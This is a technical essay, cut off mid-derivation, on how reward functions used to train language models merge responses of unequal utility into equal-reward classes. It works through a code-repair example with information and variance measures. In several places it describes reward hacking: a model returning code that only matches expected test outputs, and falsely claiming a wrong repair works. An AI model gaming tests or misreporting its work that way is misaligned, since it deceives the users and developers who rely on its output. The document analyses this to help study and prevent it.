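# How a reward function groups responses into classes, and what it hides about their utility

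## Responses, rewards and the utility they stand for

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an AI system might do. In reinforcement learning, developers let the system act, compute the number, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, this way after the models have learned to write from a large body of text. The model writes answers to a question, the reward function scores them, and training makes the kind of answer that scored well more likely.

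Different answers often get the same score. Suppose the question is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. One answer divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the 6 in each number and also gets 1/4. A scoring rule that compares the final line with the known solution gives both full marks, although the second is worse because a pupil who copies its method will turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. *Genesis* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about images, describes the same limit in the usual right-or-wrong signal, which cannot distinguish a correct answer with flawed reasoning from a correct answer with complete reasoning.

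A developer who trains on such scores needs to know how much answers with the same score can differ in utility, and when losing that information does harm.

### The basic vocabulary

A *prompt*, written x, is the text that a model receives. A *response*, written y, is one complete output the model could give to it, including any written reasoning. The set of possible responses to a prompt is finite because a model builds text from a finite set of word pieces and developers cap the length. The set is enormous, but the mathematics below only requires that a sum over it be well defined.

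A *policy*, π, is a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. Training changes the policy by moving probability from some responses to others. A *reward function*, r, gives each response a real number r(x, y). The *latent utility* u(x, y) is how good the response is for the people the reward should serve. A reward is a *proxy* when developers use it in place of utility they cannot measure. The policy's expected reward is the sum of every response's reward multiplied by its probability, and its expected utility is the same sum with u in place of r. Training raises expected reward, but the people who receive the responses care about expected utility.

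The word "latent" comes from statistics, where it describes a quantity that a model assumes underlies the data but that nobody observes directly. Calling utility latent assumes that a response is good to some degree whether or not anyone scores it, and that the scoring procedure captures this only partly. The assumption is easy to accept for the two answers about 16/64. It is a stronger claim when the people served want different things, because a response may then have no single degree of goodness.

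The literature on learning from human choices uses "latent" in a slightly different sense. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a latent reward generates human raters' choices, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) restates the assumption in nearly the same terms. This latent reward is whatever drives the raters' choices, so if they favour long answers, length is part of it, even when the extra length helps nobody. Equating this reward with latent utility is therefore a further assumption, which may be false.

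### Where rewards come from

The simplest source of rewards is an automatic check, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training language models this way. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, allows the check to return any whole number from 0 to some maximum K, though its leading examples are pass/fail tests and exact-match answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes proof checkers, database lookups and the results of games. It says the key advantage of such checks is that they score responses without a learned model, and the only failure it recognises is a solution that passes without being genuinely correct. But a response can also be bad when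 its answer is correct, as with the digit-striking response that gives 1/4. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports work in mathematics that addresses this problem by penalising spurious reasoning steps that a pass/fail reward would accept.

A second source is a grader who works through a list of criteria, known as a rubric. The grader is usually another language model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attach a rubric of 7 to 20 items to each prompt in medicine and science. Item j has a weight w_j, and the grader returns c_j = 1 if the response satisfies the item and c_j = 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

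r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Gunjal and colleagues give an essential item a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A rubric for simplifying 16/64 might list "reaches 1/4" as essential, "divides top and bottom by a common factor" as important and "checks the result" as optional. The sound answer, which omits the check, earns 1.7 of 2.0, or 0.85. The digit-striking answer earns 1.0 of 2.0, or 0.5, because the rubric includes an item for the method. Gunjal and colleagues treat an automatic check as the special case of a rubric with one item of weight 1. They also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which produced their strongest results overall but made the score less transparent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a weighted sum, with negative weights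 for undesirable properties, and describes the total as a "training-time proxy objective".

Many tasks have neither a known solution nor an obvious list of criteria, and there developers turn to comparisons. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a neural network that outputs a number for any response, to the recorded choices. The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

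P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting the network means choosing the parameters that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The fitted network's main advantage is that it can score responses no rater saw, but Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models of this kind tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

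### What training maximises

Whatever the source of the reward, the standard objective has the same form. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward when the policy π produces the response. The *reference policy* π_ref is the model before reward training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses, weighted by π(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The positive number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to increase reward.

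Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Çağatan and Akgün trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries without a reference policy, replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely. At a learning rate where training with the penalty stayed stable, every model with the bonus soon overoptimised, meaning that optimising the reward reduced the quality it should track. At 2.8 billion parameters, no version with the bonus beat the starting model, even at much lower learning rates. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes may be chance, but the contrast between the two methods is large. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point but carries no information about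 utility, so it can limit the damage from a poor proxy without correcting the proxy.

A common algorithm for this objective is group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the trainer samples several responses from the current policy and scores them all. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

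### Equal rewards and equivalent reward functions

An *equivalence relation* is a way of treating members of a set as the same for some purpose. It must meet three conditions: every member is equivalent to itself; if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a; and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. "Born in the same year as" meets all three, but "lives within a mile of" fails the last, since two people who each live within a mile of a third person may live nearly two miles apart. An equivalence relation divides the set into classes, with every member in exactly one class.

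Work on rewards uses two such relations, which are easy to confuse. One is between responses: for a given prompt and reward function, two responses are equivalent if they receive the same reward. The two answers about 16/64 are equivalent under the automatic check but not under the rubric. This relation groups responses into reward classes and can hide differences in their utility.

The other relation holds between whole reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues call r and r′ equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

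r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Suppose that two responses to a prompt have rewards 2 and 1, and that f adds 10 to the reward of every response to that prompt. The rewards become 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1 and the Bradley-Terry probability is still 0.73, so no comparison between responses to the same prompt can reveal f. Adding f also doesn't change which policy is best in training, because it raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount and leaves the KL term unchanged. Group-relative training subtracts f before each update, along with any other part of the reward that is the same for every response in the group.

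Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant preserves the order of the responses and, without a KL penalty, the best policy. With the penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient β, so the trained policy moves further from the reference policy.

The two relations are distinct. Adding f(x) changes the scores attached to the classes but leaves every response in the same class. Two reward functions can also produce the same classes but rank them differently. For example, r and −r give equal scores to exactly the same pairs of responses but rank the rest in opposite orders.

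Two reward functions can also count as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policy, which is a looser standard than agreeing on every comparison. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned the order A, C, B. The system goes to A, as the user wishes, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. The paper's own definition of equivalence excludes this case because it guarantees the same optimal policies however the environment responds to the system's actions.

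In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how far several kinds of data can determine a reward function, assuming unlimited data. They considered tasks with many steps and a reward at each step, and examined which changes to a reward function would leave the data unchanged. If such changes exist, the reward function is only *partially identifiable*, meaning that no amount of that data can settle which version is true.

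When raters compare complete courses of action and err in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, their comparisons provably leave little ambiguity about the reward function. The comparisons do not determine the rewards of events that can never occur. They also cannot rule out one form of potential shaping, which adds an amount to the reward on entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. This form shifts the total reward of every complete course of action by the same constant, which corresponds to f(x) for a single prompt.

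Raters' mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another. If raters always picked the better option, the data would show only the order of the options. But if they err more often when the gap is small, the error rate measures the gap, so a 73 per cent preference implies a lead of about 1. This result depends on raters erring in exactly this pattern, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) raise the same difficulty for methods that infer a reward from observed behaviour, and note that human data differ visibly from what the standard assumptions predict.

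Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result for the intended purpose. Skalse and colleagues call a data source sufficient for a purpose when this holds, and most of the sources they studied are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment that the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they give only an order of preference, which is not enough to determine choices between gambles. A source may also stop being sufficient when the environment changes. A reward function inferred from observed behaviour may take almost any value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one.

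All these theorems concern uncertainty about which reward function is the true one. The automatic check on 16/64 involves no such uncertainty, because its developers wrote the function and know its value for every possible response. It still gives both answers a 1.

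## The classes a reward creates and the utility information they lose

Two answers to one fraction problem can show that a reward loses a distinction, but measuring how much it loses takes a larger example. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a faulty function. The developers run the function's tests on the repaired function and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model has only six possible responses, which keeps the arithmetic short.

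| Response | What the user receives | Reference probability | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A sound repair | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | A clumsy but correct repair | 0.20 | 6 | 1 |
| C | Code that returns only the values the tests expect | 0.10 | −4 | 1 |
| D | A message that the model found no repair | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | A partial repair | 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| F | A wrong repair with the claim that it works | 0.30 | −5 | 0 |

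The reference probability is how often the model gives each response before reward training. The utilities are invented, since nobody observes the real ones. Response C has negative utility because the user will install it and later find that the function still fails on every input outside the tests. Response E fails the tests but saves the user some work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such gaps are common, because a specification contains many requirements and a test suite checks only some of them.

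### Reward classes and the quotient

For a fixed prompt x, we can shorten r(x, y) to r(y) and write y ~ y′ when r(y) = r(y′). This is an equivalence relation because equality between numbers is one. Gleave and colleagues need a longer proof for their relation between whole reward functions, because they have to find a suitable scale factor and shaping term for each of the three conditions that define an equivalence relation.

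The relation divides the six responses into two reward classes, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. The *quotient* is the set of these classes, so it has two elements. Any function divides its inputs in this way, putting all inputs with the same output into one block. Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, calls this the function's inverse-image partition.

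The reward function now factors into two steps. A map q sends each response to its class, and a second map r̄ reads off the number that belongs to the class:

r(y) = r̄(q(y))

q maps response C to the class {A, B, C}, and r̄ maps that class to 1. The second step loses no information, because different classes have different numbers. All the loss happens in the first step, which keeps the class but not which of its members the response was.

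A reward with k possible values creates at most k classes, so a response's class label carries at most log₂ k *bits* of information. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit, and a whole-number mark from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.32 bits. A reward model that outputs a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 different outputs, which carry at most 16 bits.

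Even 65,536 classes are far fewer than the possible responses. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can write 10⁵⁰ different texts that are ten pieces long, so at least one reward class must contain more than 10⁴⁵ of them. Most of those texts are gibberish, and giving them the same score does no harm. A large class loses information about utility only if its members differ in utility.

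### When reward determines utility

Someone who sees only the reward can work out the utility in exactly one circumstance.

**Factorisation test.** The utility u is constant on every reward class if and only if some function g satisfies u(y) = g(r(y)) for every response y.

*Proof.* Suppose that g exists, and take two responses y and y′ from the same class. Then r(y) = r(y′), so g(r(y)) = g(r(y′)), which means u(y) = u(y′). Utility is therefore constant on the class. Now suppose instead that utility is constant on every class. For each reward value v that occurs, choose any response with that reward and let g(v) be its utility. The choice makes no difference, because every response with reward v has the same utility. So g is well defined, and g(r(y)) = u(y) for every y. ∎

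Li (2026) states this classical result for continuous functions in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, a paper about which distinctions a learning system's memory must keep. Every function on a finite set is continuous, so only the constancy requirement remains.

The repair example fails the test because responses A and C have the same reward, 1, but different utilities, 10 and −4. No g can return both utilities from the same reward.

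The same test applies to any other property of a response, such as whether it offers code as a complete repair. A, B and C all do, so we can infer this property from a reward of 1, but we can't tell from a reward of 0 because F does and D does not. As Li stresses, we have to choose the properties first, because a grouping that preserves information about one property may lose information about another.

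A reward can pass the test and still be bad to maximise, because the test checks only whether reward determines utility, not whether the two rise together. If r = −u, reward determines utility perfectly, but training would favour F over everything else.

It also sharpens an idea from the literature on reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the true objective as a function f(z; x, y), where z is a rich set of features such as truthfulness, tone and safety. Since developers cannot measure z fully, they use an evaluator

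e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

where C is a "compression operator". C gives many different behaviours the same score, and so, as Wang and colleagues observe, it creates equivalence classes. They locate the trouble in the reduction of many dimensions to a single score. But f also returns a single number, and it also gives many behaviours the same value. Compression loses information about utility only where C has one value and f has several. *Optimizing the Score* takes up Wang and colleagues' hypothesis with a related caution: compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur.

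### Merging and splitting

Equal utility is also an equivalence relation, so it groups responses into classes too. The reward classes and the utility classes can differ on a pair of responses in two ways. *Merging* means giving equal reward to responses of unequal utility, and *splitting* means giving unequal reward to responses of equal utility. The table shows how often each occurs when two responses are drawn independently from the reference policy.

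| | Equal utility | Unequal utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal reward** | Both treat the pair as equal: 0.20 | Merging: 0.32 |
| **Unequal reward** | Splitting: 0 | Both separate the pair: 0.48 |

No two of the six responses have equal utility, so the 0.20 comes entirely from draws in which the same response comes up twice. For the same reason, there is no splitting.

Ellerman calls a pair in different blocks a *distinction*, and the probability of drawing such a pair the partition's *logical entropy*. Logical entropy equals 1 minus the sum of the squared block probabilities. It is 0.80 for utility and 0.48 for the reward. The difference, 0.32, is the probability of a merged pair, so the tests lose 40 per cent of the distinctions in utility. Corrado Gini published the formula in 1912 as an index of mutability, Alan Turing used the sum of squares in wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use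 the formula to measure species diversity.

A reward without merging passes the factorisation test. Swapping r and u in the proof shows that utility determines reward exactly when there is no splitting. If there is neither merging nor splitting, reward and utility group the responses identically.

A reward function can separate two responses and still rank them in the wrong order. The tests rank C above both D and E, although C is worse than either. Such reversals account for 0.06 of the 0.48 in the table.

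Learned reward models often split responses that should receive the same reward. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two popular models on the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" with eight candidate answers, six of them correct. All six should receive the same reward, because the prompt asks only for a winner. One model, Skywork, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It also scored Farah below Jack Sock, a wrong answer, who received −18.8. The other model, ArmoRM, split correct answers and also merged a correct answer with a wrong one. It gave Djokovic 0.084 and Juan Sebastián Cabal, Farah's doubles partner, 0.031. Martina Hingis, a wrong answer, received the same score as Cabal to three decimal places.

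Viswanathan and colleagues propose a rate for each kind of disagreement:

Discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) | u(a) > u(b))

Specificity = P(r(a) = r(b) | u(a) = u(b))

Merging and reversals both lower discriminative ability, while splitting lowers specificity. In the repair example, pairs of unequal utility make up 0.80 of all draws, and those the tests rank correctly make up 0.42, so discriminative ability is 0.42/0.80, or 52.5 per cent. Specificity is 100 per cent, but only because every pair of equal utility is one response drawn twice. Reward models almost never give exactly equal outputs, so Viswanathan and colleagues count small gaps as ties. When gaps of up to 3 counted as ties, Skywork had a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent on the Wimbledon prompt.

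They also prove that a reward model's usual accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs. In the repair example, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.525 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.62. A benchmark without equal pairs gives specificity no weight, so a reward model can score perfectly on it however often it splits equal pairs elsewhere. Viswanathan and colleagues find that evaluations typically leave out equal pairs because they assume one response is always better than the others.

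### How much utility the reward leaves unknown

Counting pairs treats the gap between A and C the same as the gap between A and B. Measuring the size of the loss starts from the *class mean*, the average utility of a reward class, with each response weighted by its probability under a stated policy. For the reference policy the class means are

Pass: (0.10 × 10 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.10 × (−4)) / 0.40 = 4.5

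Fail: (0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.30 × (−5)) / 0.60 = −1.5

The average over all six responses is 0.9. A passing response is worth 6 more than a failing one on average, so the tests are informative. When only a response's reward is known, the class mean is the guess at its utility that minimizes the average squared error.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, shows how good that guess is. The variance of utility under the reference policy is 27.29, and it divides into a part between classes and a part within them. With p_c for the probability of class c, m_c for its mean, V_c for the variance inside it and m for the overall mean, the formula is

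Var(u) = Σ p_c (m_c − m)² + Σ p_c V_c

The between-class part of the variance in utility is 0.40 × (4.5 − 0.9)² + 0.60 × (−1.5 − 0.9)² = 8.64. The variance is 26.75 inside the passing class and 13.25 inside the failing class, so the within-class part is 0.40 × 26.75 + 0.60 × 13.25 = 18.65. The reward therefore accounts for 32 per cent of the variance and leaves 68 per cent unexplained. Knowing the reward reduces the typical error of the best guess of a response's utility only from 5.22 to 4.32.

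The same figures can also be expressed in terms of pairs of responses, because variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Ellerman uses this relationship to link logical entropy with ordinary statistics. Two responses drawn independently have an average squared difference in utility of 54.58. If the second must come from the same reward class as the first, the average is still 37.30.

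*Shannon entropy* measures uncertainty in bits and ignores the size of the differences. For probabilities p_i it is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Before anyone sees the reward, the uncertainty about utility is 2.45 bits. The three utilities in the passing class have probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which leaves 1.50 bits. The three utilities in the failing class have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which leaves 1.46 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each class, is 1.48 bits, so the reward removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

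That is almost the full bit that a pass/fail reward can carry, but a different two-valued reward would account for much more of the variance in utility. A reward of 1 for the responses with positive utility, A, B and E, would carry exactly 1 bit and account for 22.09 of the 27.29 in variance, compared with 8.64 for the tests. The number of bits depends on how evenly the classes divide the probability, but the variance accounted for also depends on which responses are in each class.

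Entropy also doesn't measure how bad the worst member of a class is. If C's utility were −40 instead of −4, perhaps because the faulty function controls payments, the reward would still leave 1.48 bits unknown. But the within-class variance would rise to 177.05 out of a total of 179.21, and the mean utility of the passing class would fall to −4.5, below that of the failing class.

A third measure is how much the reward helps someone who must make a choice. Suppose she can name a reward class and then receives a response drawn from it according to the reference probabilities. If she names the passing class, she gets an average utility of 4.5. With no information she would average 0.9, and if she could see each response's utility she would pick A and get 10. The reward therefore adds 3.6 of the 9.1 that full information would add.

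*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows with a small example that more bits do not always mean better decisions. A hidden state is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. An agent earns 1 by choosing the first of two actions in state 1 or the second in state 2, and earns nothing in state 0. The agent sees only an instrument's reading, which is always 0 in state 0 and always 1 in state 2. In state 1 the reading is 1 two times in three, so it is usually the same in the two states where the choice matters. With the best use of the readings, the agent earns 3/8 on average.

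If the instrument's input is blurred so that it treats states 0 and 1 alike and reads 0 two times in three in either, its reading carries less information about the state, 0.31 bits instead of 0.66. But it now separates state 1 from state 2 more often, and the agent earns 1/2. The extra bits had mostly identified state 0, where the agent's choice made no difference. A developer who compares two rewards by how many bits they carry could likewise prefer one whose extra distinctions between responses have no value.

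### Why the figures depend on the policy

Every figure so far uses the reference probabilities as weights and would change with different weights. Suppose a second model passes the tests equally often, but mostly by returning the expected values. It gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.02, 0.02 and 0.36, and D, E and F as often as before.

| Measure | Reference policy | Policy that favours C |
|---|---|---|
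| Mean of the passing class | 4.5 | −2.8 |
| Mean of the failing class | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Variance of utility | 27.29 | 13.70 |
| Variance between classes | 8.64 | 0.41 |
| Bits about utility still unknown | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Average utility from choosing the better class | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The reward function and its classes are the same in both columns. Under the second policy, however, the chooser would do better to name the failing class than the passing one. The reward now accounts for only 3 per cent of the variance. Yet fewer bits remain unknown, because nine out of ten passing responses are C, so an observer who sees a pass can usually guess the response.

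The class mean changes with the policy because it weights each response by its probability under that policy. The variance and entropy measures and the chooser's draw depend on the same probabilities. A developer who estimates a class mean by sampling one model therefore cannot use that estimate for another model, or for the same model after training has changed its probabilities.

The factorisation test fails whenever a class contains two responses of unequal utility, however rare they are. The range of utility within each class is also fixed, at 14 for the passing class and 8 for the failing class. Neither fact depends on how the responses are weighted. Together they show how large the loss could be under some policy, but calculating the average loss requires a stated policy. Under a policy that never gives C, the worst passing response has utility 6.

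### Why processing the reward cannot recover the loss

If the developers have stored only the rewards, no calculation on them can recover the missing distinctions. Any such calculation produces a number f(r(y)), and if r(y) = r(y′), then f(r(y)) = f(r(y′)). Two responses in the same class therefore stay together whether f is a formula, a neural network or a lookup table, although f may merge different classes. Adding random noise doesn't help either, since A and C would receive noise from the same distribution.

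Blackwell's theorem extends this to decisions. A signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it by processing the other signal, possibly with added noise. Someone who has the original signal can do that processing herself and then act exactly as the holder of the garbled signal would, so the original is at least as useful for every decision. Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, the other is a garbling of it. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019), which studies how information about one target divides among several signals, uses this theorem as the basis for its account of when one signal contains no more information than another.

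The blurred instrument fits this rule because the blurring happened before the reading and changed which states produced which readings. Similarly, hiding part of a response from an error-prone grader might make the grader's score more useful, but processing the score afterward cannot make it more useful.

Recovering a lost distinction requires a second signal that depends on the response itself. The developers might run each repaired function on inputs outside the test suite and record s = 1 if every output is correct. A and B get 1, and the other four get 0. Used together, r and s put two responses in the same class only if they agree on both values. Ellerman calls this the *join* of two partitions: its blocks are the non-empty overlaps between a block of one and a block of the other. Here the join has three classes:

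{A, B}, {C}, {D, E, F}

The new signal splits {A, B, C} into {A, B} and {C} and leaves {D, E, F} whole. The variance within classes drops from 18.65 to 9.02, and the uncertainty about utility drops from 1.48 bits to 1.15. A chooser who can pick any of the three classes takes {A, B} and gets an average utility of 7.33. A second signal helps only if it splits an existing class, so one that is constant within each class, such as a repeat of the same tests, would add nothing. The developers must also keep the two signals separate, because adding them into one number can put separated responses back into the same class.

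Li's paper gives the size of the smallest extra record that always recovers the information a merge removes. If only the reward and this record will be available later, the record needs log₂ K bits, rounded up, where K is the largest number of different values that share a class. Each class in the repair example contains three utilities, so two bits are enough to identify the utility of every response. The 1.48 bits found earlier are an average under one policy, whereas the two bits must cover every response that can occur. Developers must write the record while they still have the response, because they cannot derive it from the reward alone.

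### Rescaling and near-ties

If f is strictly increasing, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, then replacing a reward r with f(r) keeps the same classes in the same order. In particular, f(r(y)) = f(r(y′)) exactly when r(y) = r(y′). For example, if rewards of 0 and 1 become −5 and 100, A, B and C still share the higher reward. Rounding or capping a reward can merge classes, because it can give unequal rewards the same value.

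Two reward functions can put responses in the same classes, in the same order, and still differ in ways that matter for training. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the worst and the best response half the time each has an expected reward of 1.5, which beats the 1 from always giving the middle response. A strictly increasing change turns the rewards into 0, 2 and 3. The mixed policy still has an expected reward of 1.5, but always giving the middle response now earns 2. Skalse and Abate distinguish between reward functions that have the same optimal policies and reward functions that order all policies the same way. The two reward functions in this example have the same optimal policy, which always gives the best response, but they order the other policies differently.

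Developers often want to ignore small differences in reward. However, counting two responses as equivalent when their rewards differ by at most 1 does not produce classes, because this relation is not transitive. Rewards of 0 and 0.6 are within 1 of each other, and so are 0.6 and 1.2, but 0 and 1.2 are not. No grouping can therefore put two responses together exactly when their rewards differ by at most 1.

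Li's remedy is to choose a true partition and state how much rewards may vary within a cell. For instance, one cell could hold rewards from 0 up to but not including 1, and the next those from 1 up to but not including 2. Rewards in the same cell then differ by less than 1. However, the boundary at 1 separates 0.6 from 1.2 but leaves 0 and 0.6 in the same cell, although both pairs differ by 0.6. Moving the boundary only changes which nearby rewards it separates.

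The same difficulty arises for human judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with 1,000 cups of coffee. The first cup has no sugar, and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might call them equally good. If equal goodness were transitive, the unsweetened cup would be as good as the one with 999 grains, but a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee clearly prefers the unsweetened one.

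Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference that does not assume indifference is transitive. The theory adds a *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change in utility that a person can detect from a given level.

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that utility is a whole number, so each prompt has finitely many classes of equally good responses. They defend this partly by saying that people can perceive only limited differences between responses. But a limit on perception does not by itself divide responses into classes. The coffee drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, yet the cups do not fall into classes of equally good cups. The assumption holds if utility comes in steps, as it does when an answer names either a winner or somebody else. For the quality of an essay, it is an approximation, and somebody has to choose the boundaries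 between classes.

### What a tie means in utility theory

Economists used classes of this form long before language models existed. If a person is indifferent between options that are equally good for her, and indifference is transitive, then the options divide into indifference classes. When the options are combinations of goods, these classes appear on a graph as indifference curves. Formally, indifference classes are the utility classes described earlier, the sets on which u is constant.

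In the logic of preference, indifference is a judgement that two options are equal in value. A tie in reward looks the same but can arise without that judgement. A and C tied because the outputs of both matched a list of expected values. The tie shows only that the tests detected no difference, and the tests did not cover inputs outside the list.

Theories of preference distinguish options that nobody has compared from options that are equally good. A preference is *complete* if, for any two options, one is better or they are equal. According to the encyclopedia, people often neither have nor need complete preferences. Someone who knows that she wants the first of five objects can leave the other four unranked without being indifferent between them.

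A reward function gives every response a real number, so it must either rank one of two responses higher or tie them, even when they differ in a way the check doesn't test. The pass/fail reward ties A with C in such a case. From the numbers alone, nobody can tell whether tied responses were judged equal in value or were never compared on that difference.

The missing comparison may be easy or impossible to supply. A programmer who read A and C would quickly rank them, so their tie comes from a lack of knowledge. In other cases, according to the encyclopedia, an incomplete preference could be completed in several ways, or in none, because the options have advantages that nobody can put on a common scale. Giving two such responses a reward of 1 each would hide a disagreement about value that inspecting them further could not settle.

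Grouping options also does not require treating the members of a group as equal. In *Choice with Endogenous Categorization*, Ellis and Masatlioglu (2021) model people who first sort options into categories, such as gains and losses relative to what they have now, and then evaluate each option by a rule that depends on its category. People in this model still prefer some gains to others. The pass/fail reward sorts responses in a similar way but does not then evaluate them within each category, so the ranking there is lost.

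A small improvement can show whether a tie means that two options are equally good. If they are, slightly improving one should make it better than the other. This follows from a standard condition on preferences, that if one option is better than a second, and the second is as good as a third, then the first is better than the third. Suppose the model adds a clear explanation to the sound repair A, which raises its utility from 10 to 12. If A and C had been equally good, A would now be better. But A's reward is still 1, the same as C's, so their tie in reward does not mean that they are equally good.

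## What training does among responses with equal reward

In the repair example, the sound repair A, the clumsy repair B and the deceptive code C all earn a reward of 1. How well the trained model serves its users depends on how it divides its probability among these three, and the reward does not determine that division.

### Expected reward alone

Suppose that training maximises expected reward with no KL penalty. With a pass/fail reward, expected reward is the probability of passing, so every policy that gives only A, B or C reaches the maximum of 1. The expected utility of these policies can be anything from −4, for a policy that always gives C, to 10, for one that always gives A.

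Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the objective completely flat over this set of policies. Always writing the same correct answer scores as well as varying among all the correct answers. The gradient of expected reward is zero for all these policies, so training stops at whichever of them it reaches first. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the KL penalty for models that write long chains of reasoning, which leaves nothing in the objective to favour one of these policies over another.

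### What the KL penalty selects

Written out for one prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

To find its maximum, define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

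J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

The ratio between two responses under π* is

π*(y) / π*(y′) = (π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

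If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. A, B and C started with probabilities in the ratio 1:2:1, and they keep that ratio at every β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β therefore does not make a correct but unlikely answer more probable relative to a correct and likely one. But they calculate that when rewards differ by 0.1, at the common setting of β = 0.001, the ratio shifts in favor of the higher-reward response by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

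The KL divergence itself shows why the ratios survive. It splits into a part between classes and a part within them:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(c) log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) + Σ π(c) KL(π(·|c) ‖ π_ref(·|c))

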